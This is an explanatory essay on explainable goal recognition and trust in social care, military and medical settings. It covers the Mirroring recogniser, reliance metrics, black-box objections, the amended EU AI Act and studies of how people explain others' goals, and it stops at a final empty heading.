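# Explaining goal recognition: how it affects trust in social care, military planning and medical support

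## What goal recognition, explanation and trust mean

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's unstated goal from a sequence of its observed actions. The agent can be a person, a vehicle, a ship or a piece of software, and the system that infers the goal is called the recogniser. Meneguzzi and Fraga Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, list smart homes, workplace safety and help for disabled people among the uses of goal recognition. In social care, military planning and medical support, a wrong inference can do serious harm. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, argue that recognisers used in these fields must be able to explain their conclusions in terms people understand, because people will otherwise struggle to trust the recognisers.

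The claim that explanations make people trust a recogniser more is easy to confuse with the claim that they help people trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. A study can provide evidence for the first claim and against the second.

### From observed actions to a probability for each goal

A goal recognition problem has four parts. The domain model describes the facts that can hold in the agent's world, the actions that can change them, and the cost of each action. The initial state describes the world at the start. The candidate goals are a finite list of things the agent might be trying to achieve. The observations are an ordered record of what the agent did, usually with gaps. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, define this record as a subsequence of the agent's full plan, so the actions are in the right order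 but any of them may be missing. The usual output is a posterior probability for each candidate goal, meaning how likely that goal is given the observed actions.

*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a navigation system that monitors a car. The car may be heading for a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. It drives straight on for a while, turns right onto Main Street, and then passes the turn-off for the petrol station.

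Their recogniser is Mirroring, an algorithm named after the brain's mirror neuron system. It depends on a planner, a program that finds the least-effort sequence of actions from a given state to a given goal. The idea is that agents don't waste much effort, so if the car's route would be a detour on the way to the park, the park becomes a less likely goal.

Before the car moves, the planner works out the best route from the start to each of the three destinations. After each observation, Mirroring builds a second route to each destination by joining the stretch the car has already driven to the best route onward from its current position. Then it compares the two routes. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, use a simple ratio for this:

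score of a goal = cost of the best plan to it ÷ cost of the plan to it that begins with the observed actions

A score of 1 means that the agent has acted as efficiently as possible so far if this is its goal. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns it into a probability. This step assumes that every goal was equally likely beforehand, a simplification that Vered and Kaminka acknowledge.

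Suppose the supermarket is 10 blocks from the start by the best route, and the petrol station and the park are 8 blocks each. The car's first two blocks are on the best route to all three. It then turns right and drives two more, which would make a trip to the park 12 blocks in total, so the park's score drops to 8/12. After another two blocks, the car has passed the turn-off for the petrol station. Doubling back would now make the whole trip 12 blocks for the petrol station and 16 for the park, while the trip to the supermarket would still be 10.

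| Blocks driven | Supermarket | Petrol station | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The supermarket scores highest, but its 0.46 is less than half of the total, even though the car has made no wrong turns on the way there. The invented distances don't explain this, because the evidence scores that Alshehri and colleagues publish for their own version of the car imply roughly 0.49 for the supermarket, 0.31 for the petrol station and 0.19 for the park. The 0.46 is a rescaled ratio of route lengths and can be computed without checking where cars actually go, so an operator would be wrong to read it as "46 per cent of cars that drive like this end up at the supermarket".

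Mirroring calls the planner once per goal at the start and once per goal after each observation, so three goals and six observations take 21 calls. An earlier formulation by Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner solves two planning problems per goal, one for a plan that fits the observations and one for a plan that departs from them. Repeating that after every observation would take 36 calls in the same example. Vered and Kaminka also describe a shortcut that drops a goal once the agent turns too sharply away from it. They call it risky, since a goal dropped by mistake is not considered again.

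Other families of recogniser get to an answer differently:

- Older systems match the observations against a plan library, a stored collection of known ways to reach known goals, which *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes as a hierarchy of simpler actions.
- Landmark-based recognisers, close relatives of the planner-based kind, count how many of the steps that a goal makes unavoidable the agent has already taken.
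- Learned recognisers train on examples of behaviour and score each goal by how well the new observations resemble what the model learned for it.
- Language models can do the job from a written prompt that contains the four ingredients, with uneven accuracy.

### Why a recogniser will sometimes be wrong

Better engineering would remove only some of a recogniser's errors, because the rest are inherent in the problem. The car in the example is on the best route to all three places for its first two blocks, so no algorithm could tell from the driving alone which one it was heading for. Meneguzzi and Fraga Pereira point out that when there are few observations, every goal on the list can be consistent with them.

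Goal recognition is also difficult because an agent can usually reach one goal in several ways. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stack of lettered blocks that reads DRAW from the top down. The alternative goals are ROW, EAR and RAW, which is completed on the way to DRAW. They generated five different plans for DRAW, randomly deleted half of the actions from each, and gave the results to a leading landmark-based recogniser, which identified the goal in one of the five cases.

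The standard benchmarks don't measure this, since they treat each sequence of observations as a separate problem. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore tested recognisers under the requirement that they succeed on all five versions of a goal. With a tenth of the actions visible, the share of chosen goals that were correct fell from 81 to 13 per cent. With every action visible, it fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. So a good benchmark score may be a poor guide to performance where sensors detect only some of a person's actions.

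Another assumption is that agents behave efficiently, or nearly so. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home either for a grocery shop to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the shop take equally long, and this person always picks the one that goes north through a park. One morning the person walks east. A recogniser that uses only distances rates the shop and the workplace as equally likely, but anyone who knew the habit would think work more likely. In simulated grid worlds with habits of this kind, a baseline that assumed optimal behaviour scored 0.3 to 0.5 on a measure of recognition quality where 1 is perfect, while recognisers that had learned from earlier walks scored close to 1. However, those recognisers need recordings of earlier walks towards every goal on the list.

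People depart from efficient behaviour out of habit, but also because planning is hard. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people and machines may produce poor or failed plans because they did not think far enough ahead. A recogniser that expects only small random mistakes will misjudge someone who is sincerely following a plan that cannot work.

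In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) collected 20 such assumptions from the research on recognisers that use a domain model. By default, researchers assume that the agent has a single goal and sticks to it, that it shares the observer's picture of the world and of what actions cost, and that it does not know or does not care that anyone is watching. These assumptions are easily broken. A care-home resident who starts for the kitchen and turns back to answer the door has changed goals halfway. A smuggler who knows about the coastguard's radar has every reason to sail an inefficient course to mislead a recogniser that assumes efficiency.

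Finally, most formulations assume that the true goal is on the list, but it may not be. If the driver were going to a school just beyond the supermarket, every figure in the table above would be the same. The figures might also fail to show that a car was wandering away from all three destinations, because its three scores would fall together and dividing them by their sum would hide the fall. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses settings where the set of possible goals is very large or infinite, but the experiments on explained goal recognition use short, fixed lists.

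### Transparent inference and justification

The word "explanation" has several meanings in this field. In the oldest, the inferred goal explains the behaviour, as in "the car turned right because it is going to the supermarket". Alshehri and colleagues instead want to explain why the recogniser inferred that goal, and they distinguish two ways of doing so.

The first is to make the inference process transparent. Mirroring does this well, because an engineer can look up the route lengths, redo the division and confirm that 0.46 is the right output. This helps the engineer find bugs, but it does little to answer an operator who asks "why the supermarket and not the park?"

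The operator wants a justification, a reason for this particular conclusion based on what the agent did. For the car, it might be "because it turned right onto Main Street, and it would have gone straight on if it had been heading for the park." The second half of that answer names a counterfactual action, which is what the agent would have done if it had another goal. Alshehri and colleagues choose which observed action to mention by using the weight of evidence, a logarithmic measure of how much an observation favours one goal over another.

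An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the system's output. A justification can sound right even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. For example, Gusmão and colleagues tested language-model recognisers with a prompt that requires the model to write its scores before its reasoning. The reasoning therefore cannot have guided the scores, and Gusmão and colleagues treat it as a rationale after the fact.

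A faithful explanation can still support a wrong conclusion. "Because the car passed the turn-off for the petrol station" faithfully explains why the system ranked the supermarket as the most likely destination, even if the driver is going to the school.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and reliance is whether they follow its output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does the job people want to use it for. Any of the three can change without the others changing. A coastguard officer may doubt a recogniser but follow it because there is no time to check, or trust it but overrule it about a vessel she knows.

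Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, both on average and in each kind of case. More trust is therefore an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

Researchers measure trust by questionnaire in the experiments on explained goal recognition. After finishing the task, participants rate their agreement with four statements: that they are confident in the tool, find its outputs predictable, consider it reliable, and feel safe relying on it. They answer on a five-point scale, which the researchers report as running from 0 to 100. A higher score means more trust, whether or not the trust is deserved. For example, the standard wording of the reliability statement is that the participant can count on the tool to be correct all the time. In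 their 2025 experiment, Alshehri and colleagues made the recogniser right in half of the cases, so a participant who agreed strongly with that statement was mistaken.

To measure how good people's decisions are, the same researchers use the Brier score. Participants spread their confidence over the possible answers, say three ports that a ship might be making for. For each port one takes the difference between the participant's probability and the truth (1 for the actual destination, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results:

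Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three ports scores 0.14 if the first is correct and 1.34 if the third is. Spreading confidence evenly scores 0.67 whichever port is correct. Under the formula printed in both papers by Alshehri and colleagues, complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2, although both papers give the range as 0 to 1. The 2024 paper also contradicts the formula at one point by labelling 0 as the worst score.

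For reliance, both papers cite Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, and print two fractions:

- Overreliance = wrong human decisions made when the system was wrong ÷ all cases in which the system was wrong
- Underreliance = wrong human decisions made when the system was right ÷ all cases in which the system was right

The overreliance formula doesn't match its definition. Alshehri and colleagues describe overreliance as accepting the system's prediction when it is wrong, but the formula counts every wrong human decision made when the system was wrong, including errors that did not copy the system. For example, if a ship is bound for port B and the recogniser predicts port A, a participant who picks port C has rejected the prediction but still adds to the overreliance figure. The underreliance measure is sounder, because a person who is wrong when the system is right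 cannot have followed it. When there are only two possible answers, such as whether or not to send the coastguard, a wrong person and a wrong system must agree, although the person may have made the mistake independently.

Someone who ignored the recogniser and guessed at random among three ports would be wrong two times in three, and would score about 0.67 for overreliance without having relied on the recogniser at all. So when explanations lower the overreliance score in an experiment with three or more options, people may have copied the system's mistakes less often, or they may just have made fewer mistakes of their own.

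## The argument that high-stakes inferences about intent must be explained

Alshehri and colleagues argue, in only three sentences of their introduction, that people will struggle to trust a goal recogniser in social care, military planning or medical support if its inferences are not explained. They cite three surveys of the field in support. Their paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

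None of the three papers contains evidence that explanations affect trust. Masters and Vered name medical support and social care on their first page as fields where goal recognition is becoming more important. They then discuss the assumptions that researchers make. Meneguzzi and Fraga Pereira list applications and compare algorithms. Neither survey covers explaining a conclusion to the person who has to act on it.

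Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, list fifteen challenges for the field, one of which is to make a system's output expressive and interpretable. They observe that users can easily see how a recogniser built on logical rules reached its conclusion, whereas deep neural networks are often opaque even to their designers. But they report no test of whether people trust the interpretable systems more.

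The surveys support the claim that researchers want to use recognisers in sensitive settings, and one of them supports the claim that some recognisers are hard to understand. The further claim that this undermines trust is only asserted. In *Explainable Goal Recognition Systems*, a doctoral thesis on the same work, Alshehri (2025) says more cautiously that a lack of transparency "can" undermine trust. The claim may still be true despite the weak citation, and Alshehri and colleagues went on to test it themselves.

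### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs something like this:

1. People use recognisers, or soon will, where a wrong inference can do grave harm.
2. In those settings, people should rely on a recogniser only when it is likely to be right.
3. They cannot tell when it is likely to be right unless they know why it reached its conclusion.
4. An explanation in terms they understand lets them tell.
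5. Nothing else would do this as well.

If all five hold, recognisers in these settings should explain their conclusions. This is a better argument than the one in the introduction, which is about fostering trust. A confident tone of voice might also increase trust, but nobody would think that a reason to require one. Alshehri and colleagues come close to the better argument later in the paper, where they write that human-like explanations will help people use predictions appropriately.

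The premise about use is partly a forecast. Van-Horenbeke and Peer's table of existing systems includes four for the care of older people, but in 2021 they still expected the move from research to everyday use in that area to come later. They also mention military systems that infer an opponent's strategy, and an assistant for peacekeeping operations that infers its own user's goals. The assistant's user knows at once when it has guessed wrongly, without any explanation, because the goal is their own. The argument for explanation therefore applies fully only when the system infers the goal of someone other than the person reading its output.

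The premise that people should rely on a recogniser only when it is likely to be right is hard to dispute, but the claim that they need to know its reasons to judge this is much weaker. People often judge by track record, as they do with colleagues. A recogniser could also report how confident it is. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) studies agents that seem less rational than expected because they are deceptive, drunk, or working to costs that the observer did not anticipate. Its formula detects the inefficient behaviour and adjusts the recogniser's confidence accordingly. An operator who sees the confidence fall has a reason to be cautious, even without knowing which action caused the change.

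Experiments can test whether explanations help people tell right conclusions from wrong ones, but explanations can only help if those for wrong conclusions tend to look worse than those for right ones. They may look worse when the error rests on something the reader can check, such as a sensor reading. They won't look worse when the true goal is missing from the system's list of possible goals. If the list includes the supermarket but not the school, the explanation for "supermarket" looks just as good when the driver is going to the school.

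### Four reasons to explain, and who needs each

The claim that people must be able to trust a goal recogniser covers at least four separate reasons for wanting an explanation. Suppose a recogniser in a care home infers, at three in the morning, that a resident with dementia is trying to leave the building. It alerts the night carer and lists the evidence: she has put on her shoes and walked past the bathroom. She is actually going to the laundry room to look for a cardigan.

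An explanation could help the carer catch the error. The carer may know that this resident always wears shoes at night because the floor is cold, or that the bathroom is out of order. Either fact would invalidate the inference, but the recogniser lacked this information. The explanation has to arrive before the carer acts and name something specific enough to dispute, which "high probability of exit-seeking behaviour" does not. The carer also needs the time and knowledge to use the explanation, which an agency worker on a first shift may not have.

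Calibrating the carer's trust takes longer, because one explanation on one night doesn't show how often the recogniser is wrong. Over many nights the carer might notice that alerts based on shoes are often false, but only by finding out each time what the resident was really doing. The carer would learn this faster from a notice on the wall saying that half of such alerts are false. So calibration is a weaker reason for explaining each conclusion than it first appears, at least where somebody has collected the figures.

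The resident needs an explanation for a different reason. If a month of alerts leads the home to move her to a locked ward, she or her daughter may want to contest the decision. To do so, they need to know that a machine inferred her intentions, what it relied on, and who can reverse the decision. A good track record doesn't remove this need, because a recogniser that is right about 99 residents in 100 may still be wrong about her, and she is entitled to say so. Whether residents and families want such explanations is a separate question. This reason barely applies in military planning, where nobody proposes to tell an opponent which manoeuvre revealed the plan, since that would teach the opponent to avoid it. But a civilian whom a recogniser has mistaken for an attacker has a stronger interest in contesting the inference than anyone in a care home, and normally has no chance to do so.

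The last reason is responsibility. If the resident leaves one night and comes to harm, an inspector will want to know what the sensors reported, how the recogniser scored each candidate goal, what appeared on the carer's screen and what the carer did next. The inspector needs a faithful record, which can be longer than a carer could read during a night shift. A fluent justification unrelated to the scores would send the inquiry after the wrong fault. Explanations can also move blame onto the person who received them. If the screen showed the carer the system's reasons, a manager can say that the carer should have spotted the mistake.

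### Proven reliability as a ground for trust

Some philosophers reject the premise that people need reasons from a system before they can trust it. In his 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in prescribing both because studies had shown that the drugs work. London argues that we should similarly demand careful evidence that a medical AI system is accurate at a particular task, and limit its use outside that task. He also warns that a satisfying explanation can be a poor guide to what works, because medicine has a long history of plausible theories that supported useless or harmful treatments.

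Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the position a theory, computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from testing and validation, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. On this view, opening the black box doesn't settle the question of trust, because the method used to open it also needs grounds for trust.

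Suppose a buyer must choose between a goal recogniser that is right in 95 cases out of 100 but gives no reasons, and one that is right in 80 and explains every conclusion. The explanations would make up for the second recogniser's lower accuracy only if its users corrected 15 of its 20 mistakes and never overruled it when it was right. If they wrongly overruled it in only 5 of the 80 correct cases, they would have to correct all 20 mistakes.

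The objection is strong against the claim that only explanation can justify trust, but weaker against the other reasons for explaining. Proof that a recogniser is right 95 times in 100 doesn't help a resident show that her case is one of the other five. Durán and Jongsma accept a similar limit. They hold that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief, but that the doctor must still deliberate about what to do with it.

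### Whether intent is a special case

Defenders of explanation can reply that London's standard depends on someone being able to measure reliability, which is unusually hard for intent. A radiologist's suspicion of cancer usually leads to a biopsy that tests it, whereas an inferred goal often leads to an intervention that prevents anyone from learning whether the inference was correct. If the carer meets the resident in the corridor and walks her back to bed, nobody finds out whether she was heading for the street or the laundry room.

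Stepping in before the outcome is clear leaves gaps in the record and can bias what remains. Suppose the recogniser sends 100 alerts, of which 70 are right. Carers step in at once in the 60 cases that look most convincing. In 54 of those the resident was trying to leave, but the carers never learn this. In the other 40 cases they wait and watch, and 16 residents head for the exit. The home's confirmed cases therefore show an accuracy of 40 per cent (16 in 40), although the recogniser is right 70 per cent of the time.

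Even an unbiased record takes a long time to build. To be 95 per cent confident that a recogniser is wrong less than once in 100 cases, staff need about 300 confirmed cases without an error, because a recogniser with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would have a roughly 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors in that many. If staff learn the resident's true goal only one time in ten, they will need about 3,000 alerts to confirm that many cases. By then some residents will have left and the software may have changed.

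A recogniser's success rate in laboratory tests is poor evidence of how it would perform on a night shift. Meneguzzi and Fraga Pereira point out that most researchers test recognisers on variations of a single dataset, whose problems come from a competition for planning programs and are not necessarily realistic or representative of goal recognition. They also note that almost no recogniser takes into account which goals are more common to begin with.

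The reply is correct that the reliability of inferences about intent is often unknown, but they can still be checked against what happens next, such as where a car arrives or a ship docks. A care home could run the recogniser for a few weeks with the alerts hidden from the carers, and compare its conclusions with what the residents went on to do. Van-Horenbeke and Peer also describe recognisers that question the person they are observing, which is much more practical in a care home than with a hostile ship. A resident with dementia may not give a reliable answer, but asking "where are you off to?" takes little effort and is kinder than sounding an alarm.

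Researchers can also measure outcomes without checking the inferences. They could assign some homes at random to use the recogniser, then count falls, residents found outside and needless interruptions. A drug trial can likewise show whether patients get better without establishing how the drug works. If the homes with the recogniser did better, London's standard would be met for that use, even though nobody had confirmed the goals it inferred.

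Another problem with the reply is that explanations are also harder to use when the true goal stays hidden. A carer who never learns which alerts were right cannot learn which explanations to believe, and a researcher cannot easily check whether explanations led carers to rely on the right alerts. Missing feedback weakens the case for trusting a track record, but that doesn't make the recogniser's explanations more trustworthy.

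The argument still holds in a narrower, more practical form. An explanation can improve a decision when its reader knows something relevant that the recogniser doesn't, such as the cold floor or the broken bathroom. Care staff who have known a resident for years are often in that position. A military analyst watching an unfamiliar vessel may not be, and the vessel's captain may be acting to suggest a false goal. The explanation can then be faithful and easy to follow, yet list the very actions the captain chose in order to deceive.

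### Interpretable recognisers instead of explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to a different part of the argument in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which recommends using models that people can understand directly. She criticises the common practice of training an opaque model and then using a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first in every case, because if it did, the first would be unnecessary. The explanation is therefore sometimes wrong about what the opaque model did, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also argues that when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, a model that people can understand is often just as accurate as an opaque one.

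Her advice suits goal recognition unusually well, because many recognisers already follow it. Mirroring is one example, and a recogniser built as a decision tree is another, since people can follow it branch by branch. Such systems don't need a second model to guess at what they did. The objection applies to recognisers that are neural networks or language models, whose explanations may not be faithful.

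The difficulty for those systems is their input data. Van-Horenbeke and Peer rate four families of recogniser on a scale from two minus signs to two plus signs. Logic-based systems get two pluses for expressivity, which includes how easily people can understand their output, and deep learning gets one minus. For handling sensor data, logic gets two minuses and deep learning two pluses. The ratings are the reviewers' judgement, not measurements, but logic's low score on sensor data is easy to explain. A care home's cameras produce pixels, which a person or a program has to turn into "opened the medicine cabinet" before a logical rule can use them.

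One answer is to combine the two approaches. Van-Horenbeke and Peer cite a system for recognising plans in a kitchen, in which a neural network labels the actions on video and a logic-based recogniser works out the plan from the labels. The logic-based part is interpretable. But if the neural network mistakes a drawer for the medicine cabinet, the explanation "because she opened the medicine cabinet" will be wrong about what happened, even though it accurately describes what the recogniser used. A carer can still catch the mistake by looking, provided the explanation names the action.

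The readable models that Rudin recommends still don't select the one or two facts that a carer needs. Alshehri and colleagues are trying to solve this selection problem, and their approach is compatible with Rudin's. The safest design seems to combine the two by using an interpretable recogniser and drawing the justification from the same scores that produced the ranking.

### What the EU AI Act requires

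The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some reliability, interpretability and explanation. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are either part of certain regulated products or intended for a use that the Act lists in an annex. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording after this year's changes.

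Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the transparency article doesn't require a reason for every conclusion. The system must keep automatic logs, which would help the inspector in the care-home example.

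The Act's article on human oversight comes closest to the idea of calibrated trust. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily. The Act thus treats overreliance as a danger in its own right, though this article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers rely on the system at the right times. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for a system that infers what a person means to do.

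Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024 text), a person can ask the organisation that made a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A move to a locked ward would probably qualify, but a single alert to a night carer probably would not. The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

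How much of this applies to goal recognition depends on the Act's odd definition of "emotion recognition", which the annex includes. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions *or intentions* from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data from technical processing that relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A recogniser that uses a resident's gait or gaze would probably meet this definition. It is less clear whether one that uses sensors on doors and cupboards would, even if it draws the same conclusion about the same resident.

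The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore excludes military planning, one of the three fields in which Alshehri and colleagues consider explanation most important. The exemption doesn't cover a coastguard's recogniser if the coastguard also uses it for fisheries enforcement. However, the annex's entries on law enforcement mostly concern judgements about individual people, and an inference about a ship's destination may not count as one.

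The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also changed the dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable, and the table applies it to the three fields.

| Recogniser | Likely position under the Act | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Social care, working from gait or gaze | High-risk, as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
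| Social care, working from door and cupboard sensors | Unclear; depends on the data and on the decision it feeds | 2 December 2027, if at all |
| Medical support, as part of a medical device | Can be high-risk, as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Military planning only | Excluded | Never |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the requirement to notify people about emotion recognition systems took effect on 2 August 2026. A care home that infers intentions from residents' gait must therefore tell them about the system, but the high-risk duties that would help staff interpret its conclusions are still a year away. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it did postpone the rules that define the high-risk category on which the article depends, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

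According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. The test applies to each type and model, so if a private care home buys another unit of an old model in 2029, the high-risk rules may not cover it.

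## Studies of how people explain another agent's goal

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a "clear and meaningful" explanation, and Alshehri and colleagues want recognisers to explain their conclusions in terms people understand. Neither phrase makes clear what such an explanation should contain. To find out, the researchers studied how people explain their own guesses about an agent's goal, then built a system that explains in a similar way.

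### Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour

The studies started from the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of everyday explanation. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) illustrates it with a student called Anne. She studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Her wish to do well was her reason for studying, but it was only a cause of her nerves, since she didn't choose to be nervous.

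According to the theory, people usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, which are mostly beliefs and desires. For example, someone goes running because she wants to get fitter and believes running will help. Anyone who gives this explanation assumes that she was aware of her reasons and that running makes sense in light of them, even if her belief is false. Sometimes people instead cite what led to the reasons, as in "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy", or what made the action possible, such as a skill. They explain unintentional behaviour by causes rather than reasons.

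In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that because people treat artificial agents as somewhat human, they will expect those agents to explain themselves in terms of beliefs and desires, as people do. Alshehri and colleagues present this as a research finding, but Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes it as an argument. The later evidence is mostly about how people explain machines. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite studies in which people explained robots' behaviour much as they would explain a person's.

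This habit can mislead people about what information a machine has. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person tried to trick a robot by moving a ball while it looked away. In 19 per cent of cases, the viewer explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the human was deceiving it, although robots arguably don't form beliefs about other minds. A carer who reads "I think she wants to leave" on a screen might assume that the recogniser has considered everything a colleague would.

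Malle's theory covers how people explain an action by citing its goal, but a goal recogniser has to justify the goal it inferred by citing what the agent did. The theory doesn't predict which of an agent's actions people would choose as evidence, so Alshehri and colleagues had to collect data on those choices.

### The Sokoban and StarCraft studies

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse to marked storage spots. Alshehri and colleagues used three versions. In the simplest, the player had to deliver one box to one of three spots. The other two had two boxes and either four or six spots, and in the hardest version the player could push several boxes at once. The researchers prepared six video clips of each version. Some players took the shortest route, some took a longer one or appeared to change their minds, and some got stuck. The clips stopped before the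 player finished, typically about halfway through the plan.

The study recruited 36 participants from the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After each clip, they rated the likelihood of each goal from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings in writing. Twelve explained why they had rated a goal as the most likely, twelve explained why they had not rated the other goals as the most likely, and twelve explained both. The researchers kept 828 of the 864 explanations after removing gibberish, very short answers and answers from participants who did not seem to be taking the task seriously. An appendix gives the number of clips as 15, but a total of 864 explanations requires 18.

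In their second study, Alshehri and colleagues used expert commentary on StarCraft, a fast strategy game in which players build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Professional matches have live commentators, who often predict what a player is trying to do. The researchers took an existing collection of commentary on ten tournament games, sampled 300 of its 1,387 entries, and kept the 132 in which a commentator explained a prediction about a player's aims.

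The researchers then coded the explanations by labelling the ideas in each one. They used 17 labels, taking some from Malle's theory and adding others as they read. The labels included objects, places, causes, expressions of uncertainty, and the agent's future actions. Four of the researchers separately coded a tenth of the data and agreed about 75 per cent of the time. Two of them then coded the rest.

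That raw percentage overstates how reliably the coders applied the labels, because it includes agreement by chance. If two coders each attached a label to a random 80 per cent of the explanations, they would still agree on about 68 per cent of them. The coders were also looking for Malle's categories from the start, so finding beliefs and goals in the explanations is weak evidence for his theory.

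### One telling action

The most important label for the later work was the observational marker, the observed action that counts most towards the inferred goal. One Sokoban participant watched a whole series of moves but mentioned only that the player had gone to stand above a box, and concluded from this that the player would push the box down to goal 2. Alshehri and colleagues consider the marker their most significant finding because it shows how a single action can account for a whole sequence. Their system calculates the weight of evidence to look for this kind of action.

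The marker was only the fourth most common label across the two studies, after objects, places and the agent's future actions. The label could cover more than one action, and the published frequencies don't show how many explanations relied on just one. So the data show that people select evidence instead of listing everything they saw, but they don't show that one action is the right number to cite.

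The system's explanations also name a past action but leave out the agent's likely next steps, which people mentioned more often than markers. A carer might find "she will probably try the garden door next" more useful than "she walked past the bathroom".

People's explanations also sometimes contrasted what they expected to happen with what the agent was likely to do, especially when a plan was inefficient or had failed. Alshehri and colleagues left out these contrasts for simplicity and assumed that agent and observer see the world the same way. This assumption excludes the false beliefs that Malle's theory allows for. For example, a resident with dementia may put on her coat because she thinks she is late for a job she left decades ago. A system that assumes she shares her carer's beliefs could not give that reason.

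### Answers to why-not questions

A person who explains why one goal is likely can give evidence for that goal, evidence against the alternatives, or both. In Sokoban, when participants explained why a goal was likely, those who had only the "why" question to answer brought up the alternatives more often than those who also had to answer "why not?" This suggests that a recogniser should discuss the alternatives without waiting for an operator to ask about them.

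When Sokoban participants explained why a goal was unlikely, they tended to cite an action that counted against it, such as moving away from the goal. Alshehri and colleagues call such an action a counterfactual observational marker. One participant wrote that the player "would have taken different steps if position 1 was the goal".

The StarCraft commentators never used this kind of evidence. Even when they were in effect answering a why-not question, they focused on evidence for the goal they had predicted. Alshehri and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and to an audience that already knew the game. Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that nobody asked the commentators a why-not question, whereas two thirds of the Sokoban participants had to answer one after every clip. The commentators were also speaking live about a different game, so the comparison can't establish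 whether experts want why-not explanations.

The commentators added background knowledge that Sokoban players did not need, such as which part of the map a player couldn't see. The content of an explanation should therefore depend on what its reader already knows. An agency worker, unlike the regular night carer, may need to be told that a resident normally sleeps until seven.

A later test by the same team raises a doubt about using people's own explanations as the standard. Three graduate students marked the one or two actions that best answered "why" and "why not" in each of 15 Sokoban scenarios. Their majority choice fully matched the system's in 11 scenarios for "why" and 14 for "why not". Where the answers differed, the students had sometimes given the same action for both questions. Alshehri and colleagues then showed them the system's explanation alongside the one from their own annotations,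 and all three preferred the system's. Three people are too few to settle much, but their answers suggest that people do not always prefer the explanations they produce.

### Explaining cars by their purpose

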